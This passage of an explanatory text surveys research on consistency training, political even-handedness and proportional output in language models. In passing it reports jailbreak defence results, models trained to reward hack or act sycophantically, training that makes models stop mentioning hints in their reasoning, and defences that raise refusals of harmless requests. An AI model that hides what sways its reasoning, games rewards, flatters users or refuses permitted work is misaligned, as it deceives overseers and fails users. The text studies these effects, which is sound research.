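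Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token as the model reads a prompt. It minimises the squared distance between the model's activations on the altered prompt and the starting model's activations on the clean one, over the text shared at the end of both prompts. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first tried copying the clean activations directly into Gemma 2 2B while it read altered prompts. With the copying, the model resisted users' wrong suggestions 86% of the time, compared with 49% without it. After ACT training, the model resisted them 64% of the time.

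Irpan and colleagues compared ACT and BCT on five models. Both reduced sycophancy by similar amounts without making the models less accurate on general knowledge. BCT did much better against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in role play or other text to get around a refusal. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On average across two jailbreak tests, 5.7% of attacks succeeded against the model trained with BCT, compared with 38.1% for ACT. On average across two tests of harmless requests that looked harmful, the BCT model answered 75.5% and the ACT model 88.3%.

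Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, object that BCT copies too much of the model's response to a clean prompt. That response never mentions the user's opinion, so BCT also trains the model not to mention it. In cases where a hint had changed the model's answer, they found that models mentioned the hint less often after BCT. This makes it harder for anyone reading the models' reasoning to spot when hints still influence answers.

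Their own method, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), compares only how often the model gives the suggested answer. Let p be this rate on the altered prompt and p_ref the rate on the clean one. Each response to the altered prompt gets

reward = −(p − p_ref) · (T − p)

where T is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the rates are 40% and 5%. A response that follows the suggestion then earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = 0.14. Once the rates match, both rewards are zero. This is the museum's policy-dependent reward again. Apart from a shift that makes the average reward zero, it is the derivative of −½(p − p_ref)². A chatbot that flips a coin for every applicant has equal rates for Emily and Greg, so RMCT wouldn't penalise it.

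Imran and colleagues trained two models to resist one kind of misleading hint and tested them on five others. On the unfamiliar hints, RMCT did as well as BCT for Llama 3.1 8B and better for GPT OSS 20B, where BCT made no clear difference on average. BCT did better on the kind of hint used in training. RMCT mostly preserved the models' openness about hints. RMCT worked with only 64 questions, compared with the roughly 2,000 BCT needed, but RMCT sampled 256 responses to each question to estimate the rates.

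The effect of consistency training can depend heavily on which part of the model it targets. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two methods that match other internal quantities, such as attention patterns, and tested them on more problems. In one, a user rejects the model's answers up to 20 times in a row, and the model's replies sound increasingly distressed. BCT nearly eliminated the distress, while ACT and both new methods made it worse.

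### Political consistency training

GPT-5.5 listed ten objections when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered to discuss particular doctrines and movements. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this pair in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* to illustrate covert political bias, in which each answer is defensible and the bias lies in the difference between them. Their remedy, political consistency training (PCT), still scores one response at a time.

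One method uses about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two answers to the prompt "Tell me about [topic]", one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. These answers, called anchors, stay fixed. During training, a judge model compares each new response with the anchors for its topic and rates it from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with 3 as balanced. The judge can rate each response without the policy's answers on other topics, so a goal about how answers relate to each other becomes a score for each response.

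An evasive answer can be balanced too. The judge therefore also grades helpfulness, and the reward multiplies the two grades:

| Slant of the response | Broken output | Fence-sitting | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (3) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Moderate (2 or 4) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strong (1 or 5) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A helpful answer with a moderate slant gets a higher reward than a balanced but noncommittal one. In another 500 prompts, the user asks for a one-sided answer, such as how good or how bad a particular policy is. The reward for these depends only on helpfulness and ranges from −4 for the least helpful responses, such as refusals, to 2 for the most helpful. Phan and colleagues argue that training on the first set of prompts alone would push the model towards hedging, and that training on the second alone would make it argue uncritically for whatever position the user requested.

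The evaluation used 50 matched pairs of topics, such as Obama and Reagan, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. For sentiment consistency, the judge read the responses to both topics in a pair and graded how differently the responses treated them. For helpfulness consistency, it graded each response separately.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
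| Qwen3-14B after PCT | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |

A small model overtook every leading model in the comparison, and it stayed ahead when three other models served as judges. But a model slightly biased in every pair would presumably score 50% on sentiment, so 61.5% is still far from even treatment.

Despite its name, helpfulness consistency is a simple average over single responses. A model that fully helped with every left-wing request and refused every right-wing one would score 50%, and so would one that gave partial help to everyone. But at a score of 95.1%, the averages for the two sides can differ by at most about 10 points if each side has the same number of prompts.

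The training also changed the model's results on a very different test. Phan and colleagues had the model choose between outcomes for different numbers of people, and estimated how many lives in one group it treated as equal to a life in another. Before training, its exchange rates between white people and other racial groups differed from equality by a factor of about 38 on average, and after training by a factor of about 3.

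### What the anchors decide

"Balanced" in this method means halfway between two texts that Gemini wrote. If the right-wing anchor is more slanted than the left-wing one, the halfway point leans right, and the model learns to treat that lean as neutral. Phan and colleagues recognised this risk and audited four models as possible anchor writers. In 55% of GPT-5.5's pairs, the left and right versions were nearly or completely indistinguishable, while 97.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's pairs were usable. But the audit checked only that the anchors differed and that neither slanted the wrong way. If the left anchor were two steps left of centre and the right anchor one step right, the pair could pass even though its midpoint would be half a step to the left.

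The anchors also require more than consistency. Phan and colleagues point out that someone who hates cats isn't biased against them if they hate all animals equally. By that standard, a chatbot that is equally harsh about Democrats and Republicans is consistent. PCT would still penalise it, because its harsh answers about Democrats resemble the right-wing anchor and its harsh answers about Republicans resemble the left-wing one.

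In return, nobody has to decide during training who Nancy Pelosi's counterpart is. Such decisions are still needed for the test, which pairs Bernie Sanders with Donald Trump and Whole Foods with Cracker Barrel.

The midpoint may also be the wrong target. If the evidence on a policy favours one side, an answer halfway between two slanted accounts will understate that evidence. The instructions for writing anchors forbid false claims, which helps, but an answer can mislead through emphasis even if every sentence is true. Phan and colleagues note that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position, and suggest that developers could aim for the views of a representative citizens' assembly instead.

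### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure even-handedness

Anthropic's public test, which Phan and colleagues also ran, pairs requests from opposing sides of a political dispute. A model does well if it helps with both requests when they are acceptable and declines both when they aren't. The test also records refusals and how often the model volunteers opposing views, so a model that achieved consistency by refusing everything would be easy to identify. PCT raised Qwen3-14B's score from 82% to 98%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90%, and Grok 4.3 scored 53%.

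GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 40% on sentiment consistency. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but models seem better at helping both sides than at writing about them in the same tone. Anthropic publishes instructions for Claude about even-handedness on its website. When Phan and colleagues added these to their prompts, Claude Opus 4.7's sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so it became more balanced largely by becoming more cautious.

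OpenAI scores single responses for five kinds of bias, according to Phan and colleagues. Scoring them one at a time can catch loaded language, but it can miss a difference between two acceptable answers, such as the ones about Christianity and Islam. OpenAI did compare pairs of responses in its study of user names.

### When the hint is right

Consistency training treats a user's hint as irrelevant, even when it is correct. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, RMCT and the attention-matching method. Each method used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, with a hint such as "I believe the answer is B" before each one. All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong hints of this kind.

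Gupta and colleagues then took questions that the models got wrong without a hint and added a hint naming either the correct answer or a different wrong answer. The original models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Training reduced both rates by about the same amount. Depending on the method and model, the drop for correct hints ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints.

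The training goals reward this, since ignoring every hint satisfies all of them. Gupta and colleagues tried to fix it by using the answer key to choose BCT's targets, so that the model learned to give the correct answer when the hint was right. That mostly weakened the effect on both correct and incorrect hints. Some loss is probably unavoidable, because the words "I believe the answer is B" contain no evidence about whether the user is right. A model can tell correct hints from incorrect ones only if it already knows something about the answer.

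The effect also depended on the hint's position in the prompt. When the hint came at the end, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong hints, and BCT made Llama follow them more often than before training. Llama trained with RMCT resisted these hints best. Using BCT with hints in several positions extended its effect to hints at the end, but for Llama it halved the effect on hints at the start.

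After RMCT, Gemma also showed a partial version of the useless solution. It answered D to 54% of questions that had no hint, and a model that usually answers D will seldom follow a hint towards A. The models tested were small and answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

Evidence from larger models suggests that the trade-off isn't limited to small models or consistency training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models changed their answer to match a suggestion. In half the questions, the suggestion was correct and the model's first answer was wrong.

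| Who makes the suggestion | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 21% | 78% |
| A source described as reliable | 27% | 98% |

Claude Opus 5 appeared much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most suggestions from reliable sources. Instructing models not to defer to the user also made them less likely to accept reliable sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found a similar trade-off with several methods, often even when training aimed to improve both behaviours. It argues that developers should aim for selectivity, where a model resists pressure but yields to evidence.

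Sycophancy therefore fits the second kind of consistency better than the first. The answer should change with the strength of the evidence, and an unsupported opinion should change it very little. Shapira and colleagues found that models already follow a source more often when the prompt gives it a better track record, so the difficulty is how much weight they give each source. Gupta and colleagues cite one promising approach, in which hints are right half the time and the model gets a reward for correct answers. Models trained this way kept their performance when the hint was right, but the method needs an answer key, which consistency training was supposed to make unnecessary.

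### When the starting model is bad

BCT and ACT also assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues ensured this in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only harmful requests that the model refused without the jailbreak. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when the starting model behaves badly. They trained 108 models to misbehave and then applied seven methods: BCT, ACT and five others that train a model on answers it has selected, checked or revised itself.

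Each model had one of four flaws. Some exploited loopholes in how a task is scored (reward hacking), and some misbehaved broadly after training on a narrow set of harmful examples (emergent misalignment). Others relied on misleading clues in restaurant reviews, and the rest confirmed users' wrong answers to math problems.

| Flaw | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT | Runs in which the flaw decreased, all seven methods |
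|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 points | −48.5 points | 63% |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 points | −17.5 points | 72% |
| Misleading clues | +9.5 points | −13.2 points | 50% |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 points | +10.0 points | 25% |

BCT's increase in sycophancy was not statistically significant, but ACT's was. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the starting models. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even on clean prompts, so consistency training taught them to be sycophantic everywhere. They also found that sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many different forms. Consistency training preserves a habit that appears in every answer but may remove behavior that varies between answers.

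Consistency may account for less of the improvements than the table suggests. Training models on one of their own answers to each prompt, with no comparison or selection, lowered reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged. That is well short of what ACT and BCT achieved, but comparable to the results of some of the other methods.

The risk of increased sycophancy may be small for ordinary chatbots. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models, which have had no preference training, but hardly changed in the versions with such training. Compliance with harmful requests is a more general worry. It increased in 489 of 494 runs after consistency training, rising on average from almost zero to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

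### Who decides which cases are alike

Pres and colleagues expect critics to object that consistency training only moves the difficulty, from describing good behaviour to describing which cases are related and how. They reply that the second task is easier, and that language models can help by judging whether two responses are consistent. This reply is convincing for paraphrases of the same question, but less so for differences in users' backgrounds, which Pres and colleagues want to affect the response only when relevant to the task. A name shouldn't affect salary advice, but a patient's sex can affect the right answer to a medical question, and someone has to decide when a background is relevant. Asking people to compare cases won't necessarily settle this, since their judgments can be incoherent too.

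Two of Pres and colleagues' examples set conflicting requirements. To prevent sycophancy, a model should give the same answer to users who ask the same question but reveal different views. But to respect differences in values, it should give users from different groups answers that fit their own group's principles wherever those principles conflict. (Users would state their group, and the system shouldn't infer it from characteristics such as race or sex.) The first rule suits questions of fact and the second suits questions of value, but many questions involve both. Whether $156,000 is a reasonable salary to ask for depends partly on what employers pay and partly on how much risk the applicant wants to take.

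Even a sensible definition of "alike" can have absurd results. Suppose developers decide that two applicants are alike if their experience differs by no more than a month, and that such applicants must hear the same figure. An applicant with one year of experience must then hear the same figure as one with 13 months, who must hear the same figure as one with 14. After 228 such steps, the rule requires the same figure for someone with 20 years of experience, as with the chatbot that tells everyone $150,000. Developers can avoid this by letting the figure change by up to a set amount, say $500, for each month of difference in experience, but they must then decide what that amount should be.

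## Answers in fixed proportions

Consistency training mostly pushes a policy to give the same answer to related prompts. For some questions, developers may instead want a policy that gives different answers to the same prompt in fixed proportions. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the example of how best to reduce income inequality. In its hypothetical survey, 55% of people would raise the minimum wage, 20% would expand education and job training, 15% would introduce a universal basic income and 10% would lower taxes on the wealthy. The paper suggests that a chatbot should ideally reflect this range rather than give the most popular answer 99% of the time.

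At least three different goals fit that description:

1. Over many samples of this one prompt, 55% of the answers recommend a higher minimum wage, 20% recommend training, and so on. Researchers call this distributional pluralism.
2. Over everything the chatbot writes, the shares come out right, whatever happens on any single prompt.
3. Each answer sets out all four policies, and perhaps how popular each one is.

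A rater can check the third goal from one answer. The first two are non-decomposable for the same reason as the museum's goal, since an answer that recommends job training isn't wrong in itself. These two goals differ, though. A chatbot that always takes the left-wing side on half of political questions and the right-wing side on the other half is balanced across prompts, but it gives everyone the same view on each question.

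### How training amplifies a majority

Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. Slocum and colleagues work out in two steps what KL-penalised training does with this preference. First, a reward model that fits the raters' choices exactly must satisfy

p = e^(r(A)) / ( e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)) )

which is the Bradley–Terry formula rewritten. The two exponentials are therefore in the ratio p to 1 − p. Second, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), which is the same exponential raised to the power 1/β. This gives

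π(A) ∝ π_ref(A) · p^(1/β) and π(B) ∝ π_ref(B) · (1 − p)^(1/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". With β at 0.1, training raises both shares to the tenth power. If 80% of raters prefer A and the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the odds of A go from 4 to 1 to about a million to 1, and A appears 99.9999% of the time.

| Raters who prefer A | Share of A, β = 1 | Share of A, β = 0.1 | Share of A, β = 0.01 |
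|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The policy's exaggeration arises in the second step, since the reward model's scores still contain the correct shares.

The formula extends to more than two answers if p is the share of people who would rank an answer first and their choices fit a generalisation of the Bradley–Terry model. In the inequality survey, with β at 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the chatbot would recommend a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time. It would recommend job training, which one person in five chose, about once in 25,000 answers.

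### Separate weights for variety and closeness

The KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = cross-entropy − entropy

The cross-entropy is the average of −log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses, so it is high when the policy writes things that the reference policy rarely would. The entropy measures how varied the policy's responses are. Ordinary training gives both the weight β. Slocum and colleagues propose soft preference learning, which gives the entropy its own weight, α:

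maximise E( r(x, y) ) + α · entropy − β · cross-entropy

The best policy is then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

When α is 1, the raters' shares enter the formula unchanged. The output matches them exactly only if the reference policy gives the answers equally often or β is zero. In the earlier example, with a 90/10 reference policy and evenly split raters, setting α to 1 and β to 0.1 shrinks the reference odds from 9:1 to 9^0.1:1, or about 1.25:1, so the policy gives A 55% of the time.

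Slocum and colleagues nonetheless recommend a smaller α. They trained a version of Mistral 7B with β at 0.1 and values of α from 0.1 to 1.1. Responses became more varied as α rose, but beyond some point they also got worse, and the best results lay between ordinary training and exact proportions. One possible reason is that, in the formula, raising α weakens the influence of the reference policy. If the reference policy is a billion times less likely to write a particular garbled reply than a fluent one, the reference term makes the garbled reply about 32,000 times less likely with α at 0.2, but only 8 times less likely with α at 1. Excluding garbled text then depends almost entirely on the reward model, and raters have judged very little text of that kind.

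Slocum and colleagues suggest another reason. In the preference data they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time. Much of that disagreement is probably random error, and exaggerating the majority helps remove it.

A little extra variety helped on the hardest school mathematics problems, where a model trained with α slightly above β solved 58% within 128 tries, compared with 49% for DPO. On medium problems, DPO was ahead, at 85% against 81%. These experiments measure variety, and none compares the model's answers with the views of an actual population, so the claim about proportions rests on the formula.

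### Rewards that fall as an answer becomes common

Inverse-probability scaling targets proportions more directly by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* combines it with GRPO. If 12 of the 16 responses in a group give answer A and 4 give answer B, the method divides A's reward by 0.75 and B's by 0.25, then applies the usual GRPO update. A minimum value for the measured frequency stops very rare answers from getting enormous rewards.

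The paper tests this on puzzles with many valid solutions. In one, a model has to reconstruct a three-dimensional structure from a top-down view. After training with inverse-probability scaling, the model's samples covered 90% of the valid structures, compared with 32% after ordinary GRPO. On a puzzle about cause and effect, the figures were 44% and 16%.

The paper's own equation doesn't fully support its claim that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable. The log-odds of A against B change at the rate

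p(A) · a(A) − p(B) · a(B)

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose A and B are both right and appear 60% and 20% of the time, and the other 20% of answers are wrong. The average reward is 0.8, so a is 0.2 for both right answers and the rate is 0.12 − 0.04, or 0.08. A pulls ahead although it is no better than B. But once the wrong answers have gone, a is zero for both, and only sampling noise can still move the odds. With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps equally good answers in their reference proportions. Collapse is therefore a real tendency of training, as the puzzles show, but not a necessary result of the objective.

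None of the paper's tests involves opinions, and ordinary reward-model scores would not work for them. If 80% of raters prefer A, the Bradley–Terry model determines only that A scores 1.39 points above B. A policy that answers in proportion to the scores would choose A every time if they were 1.39 and 0, but only 56% of the time if they were 6.39 and 5, which fit the raters' choices equally well. Developers would have to use the exponentials of the scores, which are always in the ratio 4 to 1.

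The method also has to count how often each answer appears, which is hard with free text because two replies are almost never identical. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count with a measure of crowding. It represents each output as a point in space, adds up how close the other outputs in the group are to that point, and divides the output's reward by the total. In a test with four equally rewarding regions, GRPO put every output in one region, while the paper's method put between 24% and 26% in each. The paper's method had a lower average reward, 4.6 against 7.0 for GRPO, because GRPO's outputs stayed tightly around a single peak.

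For opinions, the result would depend on which answers the measure counts as similar. If it mainly compared wording, a chatbot could earn full rewards by recommending a higher minimum wage in sixteen different styles.

### What comparisons reveal about group sizes

Developers who want to match a population also need to know its shares, and preference data consist of comparisons between pairs. With two possible answers, the comparisons give the shares directly. With three, they may not. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, construct two populations that no set of pairwise comparisons can tell apart. Applied to the inequality question, their example might describe two towns:

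| Ranking, from best to worst | Town 1 | Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage, training, basic income | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Training, minimum wage, basic income | 1/3 | 0 |
| Basic income, minimum wage, training | 1/3 | 0 |
| Basic income, training, minimum wage | 0 | 1/3 |

In both towns, two-thirds of people prefer the minimum wage to training, two-thirds prefer it to a basic income, and two-thirds prefer training to a basic income. But a third of people in Town 1 rank training first, while nobody in Town 2 does. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would never reveal this difference.

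Comparisons do set an upper limit on the size of each group. People whose first choice is a given answer prefer it in every comparison, so their share of the population can't exceed the lowest share that answer wins in any comparison. Kim and colleagues call this limit u. It is 2/3 for the minimum wage and 1/3 for each of the other two answers. Their algorithm gives each answer a probability proportional to its limit, here 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

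The limits add up to 4/3, and Kim and colleagues prove that every group then gets at least three-quarters (1 ÷ 4/3) of its proportional share. In Town 1, a third of people favour training and the chatbot recommends it a quarter of the time. In Town 2, the chatbot also recommends training a quarter of the time, although it is nobody's first choice. That may be fine, since training is everyone's second choice there and a rule that matched first choices exactly would never recommend it.

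Kim and colleagues judge methods by four conditions, or axioms:

- If an answer moves up in someone's ranking, its probability must not fall.
- If everyone prefers one answer to another, it must be at least as probable as the other.
- Every group must get at least some guaranteed fraction of its proportional share.
- A group that misreports its preferences must not be able to raise its answer's probability above a limit that depends on the group's size.

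RLHF without a KL penalty meets the first two conditions but fails the others. Suppose 30% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. RLHF always gives A, which has the best average rank. If the second group pretends to like A least, RLHF always gives B. Under Kim and colleagues' algorithm, the same lie raises B's probability only from 36% to 45%.

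Picking a person at random and giving their favourite answer would meet all four conditions perfectly, but pairwise data don't contain everyone's favourites. No algorithm that uses only pairwise data can guarantee every group in every population more than 2/M of its share, where M is the number of possible answers. With 20 answers, the most it can guarantee is a tenth of each group's share.

Proportional output also conflicts with majority rule. If 51% of people prefer A to B, a method that always gives the majority's choice leaves the other 49% with nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually shifts the output from proportional to the majority's choice. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The proportional version gave every group at least 49% of its share, and its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time. RLHF's recommendations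 did so 78% of the time but left some groups with nothing.

The results for language models were less clear. Kim and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on replies written for two groups that made up 80% and 20% of the population. When the groups preferred different tones, the worse-served group got 50% of its share, compared with 38% under DPO. When the groups preferred different levels of expertise, the worse-served group got 14%, compared with 13% under DPO.

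### Learning from survey answers

If a survey has already measured the shares, developers don't need to infer them from comparisons. For each training example, they can pick a respondent at random and train the model to make that person's answer more probable, with the loss −log π(y | x). If 55% of respondents chose the minimum wage, the average loss is lowest when the model gives that answer 55% of the time. This loss is again a proper scoring rule, applied here to a person's answer instead of to whether an answer was right or wrong. Each example contains no information about the rest of the population, yet the policy that fits the examples best has exactly the right proportions. This differs from preference training because the model learns to predict respondents' answers instead of maximising rewards from raters.

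*No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to longer replies. The model first writes a short marker for an opinion, such as "very bad", and then a reply that argues for it. One part of the loss trains the model to produce the markers in the survey's proportions. The other is ordinary DPO, but it compares replies only after the opinion is fixed, so disagreements between people no longer give the model conflicting training signals. Yao and colleagues trained two small models on opinions from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. Under plain DPO, the gap between the model's opinions and the population's grew during training, and results for minority opinions kept getting worse, while the new method reduced the gap.

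*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tests whether a model trained this way also matches people's answers to new questions. Jo used a one-billion-parameter version of Llama and 1,506 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. The answer options were ordered, for example from "a top priority" to "should not be done", and Jo measured the gap between the model's answers and the public's by how far probability would have to move along the options to make the two match. Training reduced the average gap from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on new ones. Making the untrained model's answers more random by a single fixed amount reduced it only to 0.17.

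Training on one topic nearly always helped with others. The gains were largest between related topics, such as when training on politics or COVID-19 helped with trust in institutions.

Open-ended questions were much harder. Jo also trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people to name, for example, something people read besides books. On new questions, the average distance between the model's answers and people's fell by 7 percentage points to 67%, where 100% means the two sets of answers have nothing in common.

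After training on the survey questions, the model also did worse at general-knowledge questions in almost every subject Jo shows. After training on *Family Feud*, it did better at them but ended about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without punchlines. These results come from one very small model, so it's hard to tell how many of the side effects would occur elsewhere.

### Setting a target share

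Sometimes developers choose the shares themselves. Khalifa and colleagues, who distinguished pointwise from distributional constraints, also showed how to train for both. Their method looks for the distribution over texts that meets the target shares and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) gives its form:

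P(x) = a(x) · exp( λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λ_nφ_n(x) )

Here x is a text, a(x) is its probability under the original model, and each φ is a feature, such as 1 if the text has a female main character and 0 if not. P still has to be scaled to add up to one. Developers adjust the weights λ, as they do the weights in group fairness, until the features' averages reach their targets.

If 10% of the original model's stories have a female main character and the target is 50%, λ must be log 9, which makes each such story nine times as likely relative to the others. Only λ depends on the population, so once it is set, a classifier can compute the score λφ(x) from a single text.

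The formula describes a distribution but doesn't provide a way to sample text from it, so a second stage trains an ordinary language model to imitate the distribution. The 2022 paper and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) both try to improve this stage by subtracting a baseline from the training signal, much as GRPO subtracts the group's average.

A target for the overall average can give odd results on individual prompts. Suppose half of the requests are for stories about a teacher and half are for stories about an engineer, and the original model makes the teacher a woman 50% of the time and the engineer 10% of the time. To reach 50% overall with the smallest change, the method triples the odds of a woman on both prompts. The teacher is then a woman 75% of the time and the engineer 25%. This meets the overall target but unbalances the teacher stories, which were at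 50% before.

Google had a more serious version of this problem with images. In February 2024 it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after users shared results that included racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range made no sense. A range is a reasonable goal for a hundred pictures of a doctor, but no single picture can show whether that goal is met. A system that handles each request separately can therefore only push every picture in the same direction, even when the historical record shows what the people looked like. A target share has to depend on the prompt, and someone has to decide which prompts should have one.

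### Is proportional output desirable?

The case for proportions is strongest when someone uses many samples. Jo mentions social scientists who use language models to test surveys, and a voter who wants to know how Californians will vote on a ballot measure. A model that gives the majority's answer every time is useless for both. Proportions also avoid the sudden jumps that Kim and colleagues warn about in training without a KL penalty, where a tiny shift in support can reverse every answer.

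A person who asks a chatbot for advice usually sees only one sample. If the chatbot answered the inequality question in proportion, one user in ten would hear that the best remedy is lower taxes on the wealthy, with no sign that most others had heard something else. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, add that the overall shares can look right for a bad reason. If a chatbot agrees with every user and its users resemble the population, its answers will match the population's views, but no user will hear a view that differs from their own.

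Vishwarupe and colleagues would rather have the chatbot acknowledge the limits of any view it gives, point out where reasonable people disagree, and change its position only for good reasons and not under pressure. A rater can check the first two in a single answer and the third in a single conversation.

Rater error is another difficulty. Suppose all raters think A is better than B, but each picks the wrong one 20% of the time through haste or inattention. The data will show an 80/20 split, and a chatbot that reproduces it will give the worse answer to one user in five. The ordinary method is right in this case because it gives A practically every time. Developers could distinguish random error from real disagreement by asking the same raters twice. Raters with settled opinions would repeat their choices, whereas raters who erred at random 20% of the time would repeat them only 68% of the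 time.

Disagreement about a question of fact is no reason to answer in proportion. If a fifth of the public believes that vitamin C prevents colds, a chatbot shouldn't tell a fifth of its users that it does. It can tell all of them what the trials found and, if they ask, how many people believe otherwise. The same approach works for many questions of value. A chatbot could give everyone the survey's figures for the four inequality policies and the main argument for each, and a checker with the survey could mark that answer right or wrong without seeing the chatbot's other answers.

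## Judging sets of responses

The obvious way to assess goals such as balance and variety is to judge several responses together. A rater can't tell from one picture of a software engineer whether the image model ever draws women, but can at least notice when six pictures shown together are all of men.

Developers of image models have a practical reason to try judging sets of responses. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) examined reward models that score one image at a time. Optimising images against two of these models made pictures of people from varied backgrounds converge on pictures of white people.

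### Comparing groups of responses

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, extended DPO from pairs of responses to pairs of groups. If G_w is the group that won and G_l the group that lost, both for the same prompt x, their loss is

loss = −log σ( β · average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over G_w − β · average of the same log-ratio over G_l )

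With one response in each group, the mDPO loss is the ordinary DPO loss. mIPO is the group version of IPO, a related method that replaces the logistic loss with the squared distance from a fixed margin.

The first test was to pick a random whole number from a given range, a task on which Llama 3 8B strongly favoured 7. Each of about 3,000 training examples paired an evenly spread group of numbers with an uneven one. On 100 new prompts, mIPO spread its answers more evenly than the single-pair version 95% of the time, and mDPO did so 80% of the time. These win rates don't measure how much more even the answers were.

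The second test used pictures of people at work. For each of 40 occupations, the winning group had six images, one for each combination of two genders and three races. The original model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, generated the losing group. The table shows results for ten other occupations. The index is the chance that two images picked at random fall into different categories, so its maximum is 0.5 for gender and 0.67 for race.

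| Training | Gender index | Race index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| DPO on single pairs | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| Fine-tuning on the balanced images | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| mDPO on groups of six | 0.353 | 0.516 |

If every occupation were equally skewed, a gender index of 0.110 would mean a 94/6 split and 0.353 would mean a 77/23 split. Fine-tuning on the balanced images alone raised the index to 0.318, so most of the improvement didn't require comparisons.

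For ordinary instructions, groups helped only when the labels were unreliable. Wang and colleagues took responses from a large and a small Llama model and labelled the large model's as better, although some were worse. Training on groups beat training on single pairs with these labels. When GPT-4o relabelled the data by quality, groups of two or three had no real advantage. Averaging explains this well. If the large model's response is better 65% of the time, the average of five of its responses will be better than the average of five of the small model's about 81% of the time, assuming normally distributed quality. The groups corrected wrong labels here, but each response could still be good or bad by itself.

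### A group score that only adds up

The mDPO loss gives each group the average of its members' scores. A group of three men and three women therefore scores halfway between a group of six men and a group of six women. It can never outscore both, so a preference for balance fails the mixture test.

Suppose every winning group has three men and three women, and every losing group has five men and one woman. The difference between the two group scores is then a third of the difference between a woman's score and a man's. The loss keeps falling as a woman's score rises relative to a man's, so at its minimum the model would draw only women. If half the losing groups had five women and one man instead, the two kinds of comparison would cancel out and leave the original proportions unchanged. With mIPO, training stops at a definite point, but whether that point is an even split depends on the margin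 the developers chose.

The experiments didn't go to these extremes, probably in part because training stopped long before reaching the minimum. In the random-number test, Wang and colleagues also added the loss −log π(y | x) for the winning numbers. Unlike the comparison, this term is lowest when the model's proportions match those of the winning groups.

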